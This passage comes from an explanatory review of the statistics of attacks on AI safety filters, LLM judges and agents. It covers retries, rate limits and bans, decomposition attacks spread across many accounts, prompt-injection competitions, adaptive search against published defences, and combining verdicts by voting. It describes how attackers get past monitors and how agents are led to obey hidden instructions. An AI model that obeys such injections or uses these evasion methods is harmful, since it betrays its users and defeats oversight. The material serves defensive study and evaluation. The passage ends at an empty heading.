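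Replacing the average with a Beta distribution doesn't always fix the problem. A Beta distribution that matches the Opus 4.5 attack success rates for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% for a hundred, far above the reported 63%. The prediction may be off because it relies on two published rates, much less information than SABER normally uses, or because the attempts weren't independent. Some scenarios may also have been practically immune to the attacks, which a Beta distribution can't represent.

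One system can have a lower attack success rate per attempt than another but a larger share of scenarios broken. In the computer-use test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded slightly more often when the model used extended thinking (7.1% of attempts versus 6.2%) but broke fewer scenarios (7 of 14 versus 9), though a difference of two scenarios may well be chance. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how many attacks will succeed across a large service, while the share of scenarios broken is more useful for judging what a persistent attacker could do to one deployment.

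In several of these tests, extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate over many attempts, though not always to a low level. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In the web-browsing test of Opus 5, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded when Anthropic turned on both its injection detectors and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Newer models have continued to improve on the injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on that test.

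### When the reply or the attack changes

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave the exact same prompt to a model that makes a new video each time and streams it to viewers in short chunks while generating the rest. Their guard scores each chunk from the generator's internal state. If the score is high enough, a slower video model checks the chunk and can stop the stream.

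A simulated attacker made up to four attempts at each of 374 unsafe prompts, resubmitting the same prompt and keeping whichever video the guard didn't stop. The guard let 34.0% of prompts through within four attempts, and the average number of harmful frames viewers saw per prompt rose from 2.53 with one attempt to 8.28 with four. When the slower model checked every chunk, nearly as many prompts got through (31.0%), but the average rose only from 0.91 to 2.34 harmful frames.

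Some videos that got through may have been harmless, since 21.9% of the unsafe prompts produced no harmful frames even without a defence. This may explain why the two defences let through similar shares of prompts but very different numbers of harmful frames. The harmful-frame totals also include frames shown before the guard stopped a stream, so a failed attempt can still do some harm. A filter that checks a finished reply before releasing it avoids this.

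The randomness in this test came from the generator. When Cao and colleagues regenerated their 599 evaluation videos months later from the same seeds, the guard's scores were identical for all 4,193 chunks. A service operator could limit this kind of retry by fixing the seed for each prompt, though an attacker could then change the prompt slightly to get a new video.

Changing the attack can help far more than repeating it. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues screened the prompts with a text filter and asked the filter's own model to reword the 366 it had blocked. One attempt got 2.2% of them past the filter, and eight attempts got 42.1% past. The formula based on the first attempt would have predicted only 16% for eight attempts. It overestimated the attacker's success in the system-card comparison, but underestimated it here because the attempts alternated between two rewriting instructions.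 The four attempts with one instruction got 16 prompts through, and the four with the other got 138.

The average therefore overstates an attacker's progress only if every attempt has the same chance of success on a given input. If the attacker finds a better method on the second attempt, the first attempt does little to predict the rest. The rewording did make the prompts less effective. Without any further defence, those that got past the filter produced an average of 14.93 harmful frames, compared with 46.25 for the original unsafe prompts.

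### What limits the number of attempts

ASR@1000 matters only if an attacker can make 1,000 attempts. Anthropic notes that its agent tests deliberately favour the attacker, who gets many attempts and can optimise attacks against the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment, and each attempt raises their risk of detection.

A rate limit slows an attacker but doesn't stop the attack. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, the attacker has an even chance of success after about 34 attempts. At ten attempts a day, that takes four days.

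A ban can stop the attack altogether. Suppose each attempt passes with probability b, and each block leads to a ban with probability d. An attempt can then pass, lead to a ban, or leave the attacker where they started. The chance of a pass before a ban is

b / [b + (1 − b)d]

With b = 0.02 and d = 0.1, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, whereas an attacker who never faced a ban would eventually succeed. The 17% is close to the 18% chance of success with exactly ten attempts, because an account lasts about 1/d = 10 blocks on average.

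Like c in cᴺ, the bypass probability b is specific to one input, and using an average across inputs can give a very wrong answer. With Filter C, 90% of inputs can never pass and the other 10% pass before a ban 91% of the time, so 9% of all inputs pass before a ban. Using the filter's average bypass probability of 0.05 would give 34%.

Bans also affect harmless users. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of ordinary conversations and a tenth of blocks lead to a ban, someone who has 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of losing their account. An operator could instead ban an account on its third block within a short period. With b = 0.02, that would reduce the attacker's chance of success to 6%. However, a harmless user may resend a wrongly blocked message, and if the filter nearly always blocks it, the user could reach three blocks as quickly as an attacker.

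A service can store its verdict on each message and return the same verdict if the message is sent again, so the attacker gets only one draw per input. However, an attack that passes by chance will then pass every time, and changing a word may be enough to get a new verdict. Matching similar messages as well would make a new verdict harder to get, but it risks linking messages from unrelated users.

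Account limits do little against instructions hidden on a public web page, because the attacker doesn't need to send anything to the service. Every agent that reads the page gives the attack another chance, so N depends on how many agents visit. If 1,000 agents read the page and each independently has a 0.2% chance of obeying the instructions, two will obey on average, and the chance that at least one does is 86%.

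### Attackers with many accounts

Account limits depend on the service knowing which accounts belong to the same person. If an attacker has a 17% chance of success before an account is banned, using five accounts raises the chance to 60%, and using ten raises it to 84%. The price and difficulty of opening a new account may therefore matter as much as the catch probability.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied a harder version of this problem, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, sends them from accounts that the service can't connect, and combines the answers. A monitor that saw all the requests together could recognise the task, but each request alone looks the same as one from an ordinary user who needs the same information or code.

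Retries matter more when an attacker splits a task into pieces and needs all of them. Suppose a task has four pieces, and each attempt to get a piece independently succeeds with probability 0.5. With one attempt per piece, the attacker gets all four pieces 6% of the time. With five attempts per piece, this rises to 88%.

Sun and colleagues proved a limit on how well any monitor can do in this setting. Let R be the maximum number of attempts per piece, and let q be the share of matching harmless requests that the service blocks, including retries. Let d be the value of q needed to stop every attack when R = 1. The lowest achievable attack success rate on the worst-protected task is then

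max{0, 1 − q / (d · [R − (R − 1)q])}

For one grouping of requests in the data, d is about 5.1%. If the service may block no more than 1% of the matching harmless requests, attack success is at least 80% with one attempt, 90% with two, 96% with five and 99% with sixteen.

The catch rate falls because the service can't treat the attacker differently from harmless users who send the same requests. To stop an attacker with R attempts, it must block the same piece R times in a row. Doing the same to a harmless user uses up R blocked requests instead of one, so a fixed budget of blocked requests stops fewer attacks.

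The result therefore depends on whether the service counts blocked requests or harmless users who never get an answer. If it counts the share f of harmless users who never get an answer, the limit becomes 1 − f/d and no longer depends on R. Allowing retries then doesn't worsen the trade-off between stopping attackers and turning away harmless users. The per-request version of the theorem should therefore be too pessimistic for a service that cares mainly about how many people it turns away.

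The proof also makes strong assumptions. Attack requests and matching harmless requests must remain indistinguishable at every attempt, including in how they arrive and how users retry. Harmless users must keep trying until they get an answer or reach the same limit of R attempts. The mix of traffic must be stable, and no request can count towards more than one task. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't cover openly harmful requests, which a good filter can block every time without affecting anyone else.

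If ordinary users' requests arrive in groups that the service recognises, while the attacker's come from new accounts, that difference can help the service tell them apart. In the most favourable grouping, blocking about 0.8% of matching harmless requests stopped every attack that had only one attempt. But with a 1% limit on blocked requests, attack success rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

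Sun and colleagues also tested working defences on 91 programming tasks with harmful purposes and 11,393 matching harmless requests. Under the conditions most favourable to the defences, a simple word-based classifier held attack success to 8.75% on the first attempt, and a system that tracked which pieces it had released held it to zero. One retry with a reworded request raised both success rates to about 99%. The retries changed the wording and could also come from a new account, so the increase did not come from waiting for a random filter to make a mistake.

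The size of that jump may partly reflect how Sun and colleagues built the test. The harmless requests all began with the same introductory text, which the original attack requests lacked. When they deleted this text, both defences' scores barely distinguished the two groups. Some of the apparent protection on the first attempt may therefore have come from detecting the missing introduction.

An attacker can also learn from the verdicts. Sun and colleagues used Thompson sampling, an algorithm that gradually favours options that have worked before, to choose the wording, the account and the amount of unrelated traffic to add. The only feedback was whether each of the attacker's own requests passed. In simulations, this attacker reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who used a single fixed approach. The defender learned much less from the same verdicts, since blocking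 a request doesn't show whether its sender was an attacker.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence against this kind of attack needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, payments, reputation or limits on new identities. They calculated that a monitor that could identify which accounts were combining their answers would stop every attack without refusing any harmless requests, by blocking only the last missing piece of each task.

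## Do crafted inputs keep working over many runs?

An attacker who gets a message past a filter may want to reuse it, for example by hiding it on many web pages or selling it to other people. That works only if the message keeps passing on fresh runs. When a filter's verdicts are partly random, a single pass is weak evidence that the message will keep passing, because some messages pass by chance.

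### How much a single pass proves

Suppose the bypass probabilities of a set of harmful inputs follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the example used for SABER in the previous section. An input chosen at random then passes 9.1% of the time. The share of inputs with a bypass probability near p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1)

An input with bypass probability p produces s passes and t blocks with a probability proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two expressions gives the distribution for inputs with that record:

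p^(α + s − 1) · (1 − p)^(β + t − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters α + s and β + t. Each pass adds one to α and each block adds one to β, so the chance that the next run passes is (α + s)/(α + β + s + t). For an input that passed on its only run, that chance is 1.4/5.4, or 26%. The chance that it passes ten more times in a row is 1.4/5.4 × 2.4/6.4 × … × 10.4/14.4, or about 0.2%.

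| Record so far | Chance that the next run passes | Chance that the next ten runs all pass |
|---|---|---|
| No runs | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| One pass | 26% | 0.2% |
| 19 blocks, then one pass | 5.7% | almost zero |
| Ten passes in ten runs | 72% | 9% |

The row with 19 blocks describes an attacker who resends one input until it passes. The eventual pass was probably luck, and the input is now less likely to pass again than one chosen at random. An attacker who tries 20 different inputs does better. If their bypass probabilities are unrelated, the 19 failures provide no information about the input that passed, which still has a 26% chance of passing again. Variants of one request are usually similar, so the real figure should be between 5.7% and 26%.

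Ten passes out of ten are much stronger evidence, but in this example only about one input in 4,300 would achieve them.

The average chance of a repeat can be worked out for any distribution. An input passes on one run and fails on the next with probability p(1 − p), which is half its two-run flip rate. If a set of harmful inputs has an average bypass probability b and a flip rate f, the share of passing inputs that pass again is

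1 − f/(2b)

The three invented filters in the previous section all have b = 5%. The formula gives 5% for filter A, 100% for filter B and 50% for filter C. An input that has passed filter A once is no more likely to pass again than any other input, while one that has passed filter B will pass every time.

Published flip rates suggest that a judge that misses an ordinary harmful request will usually miss it again. In Li and colleagues' moderation test, GPT-6 Astra missed 21 of 100 harmful requests. Its flip rate implies that it would catch at most 7.5 of those on a second run, on average, so at least 64% should pass again. For Jev, the figure is at least 95%. These requests contained no attack, though, and an attack that only just got through may be less likely to work again.

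### Requiring ten verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues proposed a stricter measure of attack success, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts an attack as successful only if the scorer returns "harmful" on all k evaluations. If each prompt has its own success probability p and evaluations are independent, the expected success rate is the average of pᵏ across prompts. As k grows, this approaches the share of prompts that succeed every time.

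The tests covered Best-of-N and three methods (PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) that use a language model to revise the attack in response to the target's replies. The targets were five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the scorers were two sizes of Llama Guard 3. Raising k from 1 to 10 produced the drop of 12 to 24 percentage points mentioned in the first section, and the drop appeared in all eleven combinations tested. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

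The ten verdicts probably concerned the same reply, because the drop disappeared when the scorer's temperature was zero. If the answering model had written a new reply for each evaluation, some of those replies would probably have been harmless, and the success rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent scorer. If so, the drop shows how often the scorer's verdict stays the same when it scores a reply again, and reveals little about whether the prompt would work again or get past a filter.

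Monteuuis and colleagues also used the measure to choose attacks. They sent each candidate prompt to the answering model several times with different seeds and kept it only if the scorer rated every reply harmful. Requiring ten successes instead of one raised the later success rate, measured at k = 10, by 12 to 30 points. This fits the Beta example, where inputs that passed ten times are much more reliable than inputs that passed once. Some of the gain may instead come from more consistent scoring, because the stricter test also removes borderline replies.

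The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The main text describes a set of 10 prompts, while the appendix gives 1,000. Success rates such as 96%, 80%, 86% and 32% would all fit 50 trials, or 10 prompts with five seeds each. The paper's summary also states that raising the scorer's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates success by up to 54 points, but its results section reports a fall of 15 to 54 points. The largest change, from 86% to 32% for Crescendo at k = 10, supports the results section. A fall also makes more sense at k = 10, because a noisier scorer is less likely to give the same verdict ten times.

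### Rerunning attacks that worked

Repeating the whole attack gives better evidence of whether it keeps working. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, after a public competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks once on every model. Many failed on the model they had originally worked on, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

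Only 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but reruns of the successful ones worked 50% of the time. If every attempt had been equally strong, the reruns would also have succeeded about 0.5% of the time, as with filter A. The rerun rate was about a hundred times higher, so the attacks that worked were mostly much stronger than the average attempt. Luck also played a part, and the scorer may have too, since a language model graded the agent's final message in most scenarios.

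Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, found that crafted inputs kept working at a similar rate. They gave an attacking model up to 15 rounds to make another model break the rules of its task. The attacker could see all the earlier replies, while the defending model started each round with no memory of them. They then replayed 62 successful message sequences three times each on the same model, and 67% of the 186 replays succeeded. Each replay included the messages that had failed the first time, which gave it extra chances to succeed, so the final message alone might succeed less often. The replays also used a stricter test of success, which would lower the rate.

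Another of their experiments examined whether the attacker succeeded by learning from earlier attempts or by luck. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 battles. Without that history, it succeeded in none of 36, though it still had 15 attempts in each. If the successes had come mainly from random variation in the defending model, the attacker without the history should have succeeded sometimes too.

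Neither study tested a separate filter, and Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch theirs off. In a service with a filter, an attack has to get past both the filter and the answering model on every run. If it gets past the filter 90% of the time and the model 67% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets past both in about 60% of runs.

### Searching for a reliable input

An attacker who needs reliability can search for it directly. Let pass(x, r) equal 1 if the filter passes input x when its random choices are r, and 0 if it blocks x. The attacker looks for the x that maximises the average over those random choices:

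F(x) = E[pass(x, r)]

Researchers studying image classifiers called this approach expectation over transformation. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to defeat classifiers that altered each image at random before labelling it. An attack image that fooled the classifier under one random change often failed under the next, so they optimised each attack image against many random changes at once.

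An attacker can't observe F(x) directly but can estimate it by running the filter m times on x. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the bypass probability. Comparing two candidates against a random filter therefore takes many runs. The table shows roughly how many runs each candidate needs for the true difference between them to equal two standard errors.

| Bypass probabilities of the two candidates | Runs needed for each |
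|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 12,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 220 |
| 20% and 40% | 40 |

Noise slows a search most at the start, when the filter blocks almost everything and small improvements are hard to see. It doesn't prevent the search, because each input has a fixed average result and more runs always give a better estimate of it. An operator can still make the search impractical by limiting the number of attempts.

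The candidate that bypasses the defence most often in a search will tend to look more reliable than it is. Suppose an attacker runs 100 candidates ten times each, and every candidate has a true bypass probability of 10%. There is a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times and appear to have a bypass probability of 40% or higher. The attacker needs fresh runs of that candidate to estimate its true bypass probability.

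Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an automated search does little better than random search if its only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded, because that doesn't show which failures came close. They gave their search more information, including the target's replies and a rating from 1 to 10 by a separate model.

They used this and other methods to attack twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four were filters that look for injected instructions: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The search also received each filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary instructions, so a filter could not have blocked them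 without also blocking many harmless messages.

These results show how well a search can do with detailed feedback, such as a confidence score, which many services don't reveal. Three of the filters are small classifiers that don't generate text, so their verdicts probably varied little between runs. The success rates also measure how often the search found a working input, so they don't show how often that input would work again.

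Human attackers succeeded even with less feedback. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. On a subset used to compare the participants with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%.

Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. MELON, one of the twelve, runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it.

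### Better prompts or more tries

An attacker with a limited budget can spend it on improving a prompt or on drawing more replies to the same prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied how best to divide it. In the simplest case, the attacker takes T optimisation steps and then draws N replies, subject to

T · C(step) + N · C(reply) ≤ B

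where the C terms are computing costs and B is the budget. For the five attack methods they tested, one optimisation step cost between 35 and 392 times as much as one reply. Most earlier attacks had spent almost everything on optimisation and then drawn a single reply.

That was an inefficient use of computation. The split that matched the harm caused by the standard attacks with the least computation drew 100 to 200 replies, and it sometimes needed only about a hundredth as much computation as those attacks. With the same amount of computation, drawing more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. The table shows results on 100 harmful requests for GCG, a method that optimises a string of text added to the request.

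| Answering model | Success with 1 reply | Success with 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B, with extra safety training | 6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B, with the Circuit Breakers defence | 3% | 12% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply but less safe with 50. The scorer made many mistakes, but correcting for its false positives lowered the success rates with 50 replies by only 1 to 3 points.

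Beyer and colleagues also compared prompts from different stages of each attack. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts over time. With the other methods, later prompts were often no better than the first. When an attack samples a reply at every step, its success can therefore seem to come from better prompts when it comes mostly from the number of replies sampled.

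A prompt that works less reliably on a single try can be more likely to work at least once over many tries. Beyer and colleagues tested a version of GCG that encourages varied replies instead of targeting a particular opening phrase. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded less often than the usual version with one reply (29% versus 37%) but more often with 50 (84% versus 79%). An attacker who needs only one harmful answer might prefer the less reliable prompt, while someone planting instructions on a web page that each agent reads once would want the more reliable one.

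The experiments had no separate filter, so the randomness came from the answering model. Repeated sampling could still get past an output filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text, since the model writes a new reply each time, but not past an input filter that always blocks the prompt.

### How many attempts people needed

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured how much effort human attackers needed against different filters. In a public challenge, participants wrote emails intended to make an AI email assistant send a message without its user's permission. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence missed it, and the assistant sent the right message to the right address. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned which of these stages each email had passed.

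In the first phase, teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 506 submissions before their first success against an LLM judge. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 159 against TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed its task.

The standard deviations were 948 submissions for the judge and 426 for the classifier. If every submission had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, but it was nearly twice the average for the judge and nearly five times for the classifier. Teams and tasks must have differed a lot. A few very long searches probably raised the averages, so a typical successful team may have needed far fewer submissions.

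These averages also leave out teams that never succeeded. When the attack also had to extract a figure from another email and GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, 60% of teams that tried got past the classifier, 32% got past the judge and 17% got past all the defences combined. Counting the unsuccessful teams would probably widen the gap between the judge and the classifier.

Randomness in the judge's verdicts is unlikely to explain the gap, because the judge recognised more attacks than the classifier. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the defences on 25,323 submissions that had triggered the email tool, the judge caught 99.4% and the classifier caught 60.4%. The classifier missed over 60 times as many of these emails as the judge did, yet successful teams needed only about six times as many submissions to beat the judge as to beat the classifier. Many of the emails had been aimed at other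 defences, so part of this difference may reflect how well teams adapted to the judge.

Some first successes in the challenge were probably lucky. The organisers generated the models' text by random sampling because always taking the most likely token made some models produce repetitive nonsense. They fixed the seeds where they could, but the outputs of one assistant, Phi-3, remained hard to reproduce. Teams could also resubmit the same email without a penalty, so a success shows only that an email worked once.

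Emails that the defences missed were less likely to make the assistant use its email tool. About 4% did, compared with 19% of those the defences caught. Disguising an instruction well enough to get past a filter can also make the assistant less likely to follow it.

### Changed wording

An attack may work reliably over many runs without being robust to small changes in wording, or vice versa. Repeating one exact input measures only its reliability across runs.

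Some attacks still work after a lot of rewording. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly but together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to rewrite successful emails with a different action as the goal. Against GPT-4o, 28% of the rewritten emails got a file uploaded and 45% got a calendar entry deleted, compared with 58% for the originals in the email task. The goals changed along with the wording, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewording.

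Rewording an attack can also make it easier to catch. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that, among other checks, compares each prompt with a store of known attacks. Its developers repeatedly reworded attacks to make them look less like the stored ones. More of the reworded attacks got past that comparison, but the defence as a whole caught a larger share than before. The developers suggest that the rewording weakened other patterns that a different part of the system looks for.

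An operator can try to block rewordings of known attacks in advance. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a blocklist for the second phase of their challenge from attacks that had succeeded in the first. They generated paraphrases of each blocked sentence, measured how far these were from the original in a numerical representation of meaning, and set a separate distance threshold for each sentence. This gives a statistical guarantee on how many paraphrases the blocklist misses, but only for paraphrases from the same generator, not for sentences an attacker rewrites in another way.

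### Changed models

Attacks succeed much less often when replayed on a different model. In the replays by Jain and colleagues, sequences that had worked on one model succeeded in only 11.8% of trials on the others, compared with 67% on the original model. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

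Dziemian and colleagues saw the same pattern. The 44 attacks in their set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

The stored emails from *LLMail-Inject* make it possible to calculate how often an email that got past one filter would also have got past another. The Phi-3 version of TaskTracker missed 23.9% of the emails, the Phi-4 version missed 11.9%, and 7.3% got past both. About 31% of the emails that got past the Phi-3 version would also have got past the Phi-4 version. The rates between different kinds of filter were very uneven. Only about 1% of the emails that got past the text classifier also got past the LLM judge, but roughly two-thirds of the few that got past the judge also got past the classifier.

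Comparing an old and a new version on stored attacks tends to make the new one look better than it is, because the attacks were selected only for working on the old one. In the Beta example, an input that passed the old filter once has a 26% chance of passing it again. If the new filter is equally strong but has unrelated weaknesses, the same input has only a 9.1% chance of passing it, so the new filter would appear to let through about a third as many attacks.

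In one comparison by Dziemian and colleagues, the stored attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The collection included attacks chosen because they had worked on the older model, which may have affected the result. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Attackers can adapt to a new version as well. In the second phase of *LLMail-Inject*, teams faced updated defences, and none succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. However, the original text classifier caught only 42.5% of their new attacks that triggered the email tool, compared with 60.4% in the first phase.

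Researchers have started to build this adaptation into their tests. The benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) optimises its injected instructions against each defence instead of using a fixed list. Some defences still provided protection, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups with more than 20,000 attacks from a model that kept revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the defended model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check replies before the user received them, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check gives the same result on every run, but the operator must specify in advance what must not leak.

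## Does running the defence several times and combining the verdicts help?

An operator can run the defence several times on each message and combine the verdicts. Whether this helps depends on how the operator combines them and on why the defence makes mistakes. Some ways of combining verdicts make certain harmful messages more likely to get through.

### Three rules

Suppose the defence blocks an input with probability p on each run, and the n runs are independent. Under the any rule, a single block is enough to stop the input. This happens with probability

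1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Under the majority rule, more than half of the runs must block. If n is odd, the probability is

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. The mean-score rule averages the scores from all the runs and blocks if the average reaches a threshold t. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability is

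Φ((μ − t) · √n / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here are the results for five runs, assuming bell-curve scores in the last column.

| Input | Blocked on one run | Any rule | Majority rule | Mean-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5% | 23% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful, usually caught | 80% | 99.97% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful, usually missed | 40% | 92% | 32% | 29% |

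The any rule catches more harmful inputs than a single run but also blocks the harmless one more than four times as often. To keep false alarms on that input at 5% over five runs, the operator would have to raise the threshold until each run blocked it only 1% of the time, which would also make each run less likely to catch harmful inputs. The majority rule nearly eliminates this false alarm, but it makes the defence worse at catching the input it usually misses. An intermediate rule that requires two blocks out of five would stop the harmless input 2% of the time, the harmful input the defence usually catches 99% of the time, and the one it usually misses 66% of the time.

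The mean-score rule uses more information than a vote, because a score far above the threshold counts for more than one just above it. But if nearly all the scores are close to zero or one, as in the reasoning guard that Na examined, averaging them is almost the same as counting votes.

The gain from repeating a defence also depends on its flip rate. With two runs, the any rule raises the catch rate by half the flip rate on harmful inputs and the false-alarm rate by half the flip rate on harmless ones. In the moderation test described earlier, where half the inputs were harmful, GPT-6 Astra had a flip rate of 7.5%, so a second run could have raised its catch rate and false-alarm rate by at most 7.5 percentage points combined, compared with at most one point for Jev.

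Five runs can take five times as much compute as one, though an operator who runs them in sequence can sometimes stop early. A five-run majority vote is settled after three matching verdicts, so a harmless message usually needs only three runs. The any rule lets a message pass only after all five runs have cleared it, but this makes retrying much harder for an attacker. A message with a 20% chance of passing one run would need 3,125 attempts on average instead of five.

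### What majority voting can't fix

As the number of runs grows, the share that block an input approaches p, the chance that a single run blocks it. A majority vote therefore approaches a fixed rule that blocks every input with p above one half and none with p below it. At p = 0.6, the chance that the vote blocks the input rises from 68% with five runs to 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. At p = 0.4, it falls from 32% to 15% and then 2%.

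More runs can therefore lower the catch rate on a whole test set. If half the harmful inputs have a catch probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, a single run catches 60% on average. A majority vote over five runs catches 63%, but a vote over a very large number of runs catches only 50%.

Voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. In the earlier test, Jev missed the same 38 of 100 phishing emails on all three runs, so no way of combining those verdicts would have caught them.

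### Using different models

A different model may catch inputs that the first one consistently misses. Suppose one judge catches a particular input with probability 0.4 and two others each catch it with probability 0.9. A majority vote of the three catches it 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority vote over five runs of the first judge. These figures assume that the judges' random errors on a given input are independent.

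The gain is smaller if the same inputs fool several models. If five judges each missed 20% of harmful inputs and their misses were unrelated, a majority vote would catch 94%. If they all missed the same inputs, it would catch only 80%. If half of each judge's misses were shared by all five and the rest were unrelated, the vote would catch 89%. Even the any rule couldn't then catch more than 90%, however many similar judges the operator added.

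For averaged scores, if every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then n judges reduce the variance of the error as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

The two versions of TaskTracker missed many of the same *LLMail-Inject* emails. 7.3% of the emails got past both, compared with about 2.8% if their misses had been unrelated. Using both under the any rule would still have caught more than the better version alone, but the shared misses removed much of the expected gain.

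Models from different companies can also share weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges from several companies accepted trivial replies, sometimes a single punctuation mark, as correct answers.

 

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks on four judges that graded translations. One attack, which combined several simple tricks, worked best against all four.

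### Measured gains and costs

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested combinations of judges for chatbots run by Singapore's public service. Their test set had 159 attacks and 770 harmless prompts, mostly chosen to be realistic and sometimes tricky. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from their reported precision, the share of blocked prompts that were attacks.

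| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 1.9% | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 3.6% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 3.9% | 1.5 |

Le and colleagues ran each judge once per prompt and combined the results with a weighted version of the mean-score rule. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. The best single judge, GPT-5.1, scored 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. The total gain is equivalent to about six fewer errors on the 929 prompts, but it required three model calls instead of one, and a wait of about six seconds instead of four if the calls ran in parallel.

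Most combinations brought no gain. Only four of the ten pairs beat their better member, only two of the ten trios beat their best pair, and none of the five groups of four beat their best trio. Le and colleagues suggest that extra models add conflicting signals. Another likely reason is that they chose the weights and threshold using only about 127 attacks at a time, so a larger group had more settings to fit to the same few examples. The best trio was also the best of many combinations, so its lead may be partly luck. They report only F1 for the combinations, so it is unclear whether the gain came from catching more attacks or raising fewer false alarms.

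Adding a separate check under the any rule can have a much larger effect, but it can also reject more harmless inputs. Li, Xu and colleagues didn't test voting, but one of their defences put an LLM detector in front of the translation judge and rejected anything it flagged. This reduced attack success from about 60% to 27% and required one extra model call. The detector also rejected a third of harmless inputs on average, and this rate varied widely between languages.

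Researchers also use panels of models as scorers. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), three scorers from different companies all agreed on 96.1% of replies, and taking their majority vote changed attack success rates by at most one or two points. The seven scorers in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) agreed much less, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers discarded replies that one to four scorers had called harmful. A live filter can't discard difficult cases, because it has to block or pass every message.

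### Randomised smoothing

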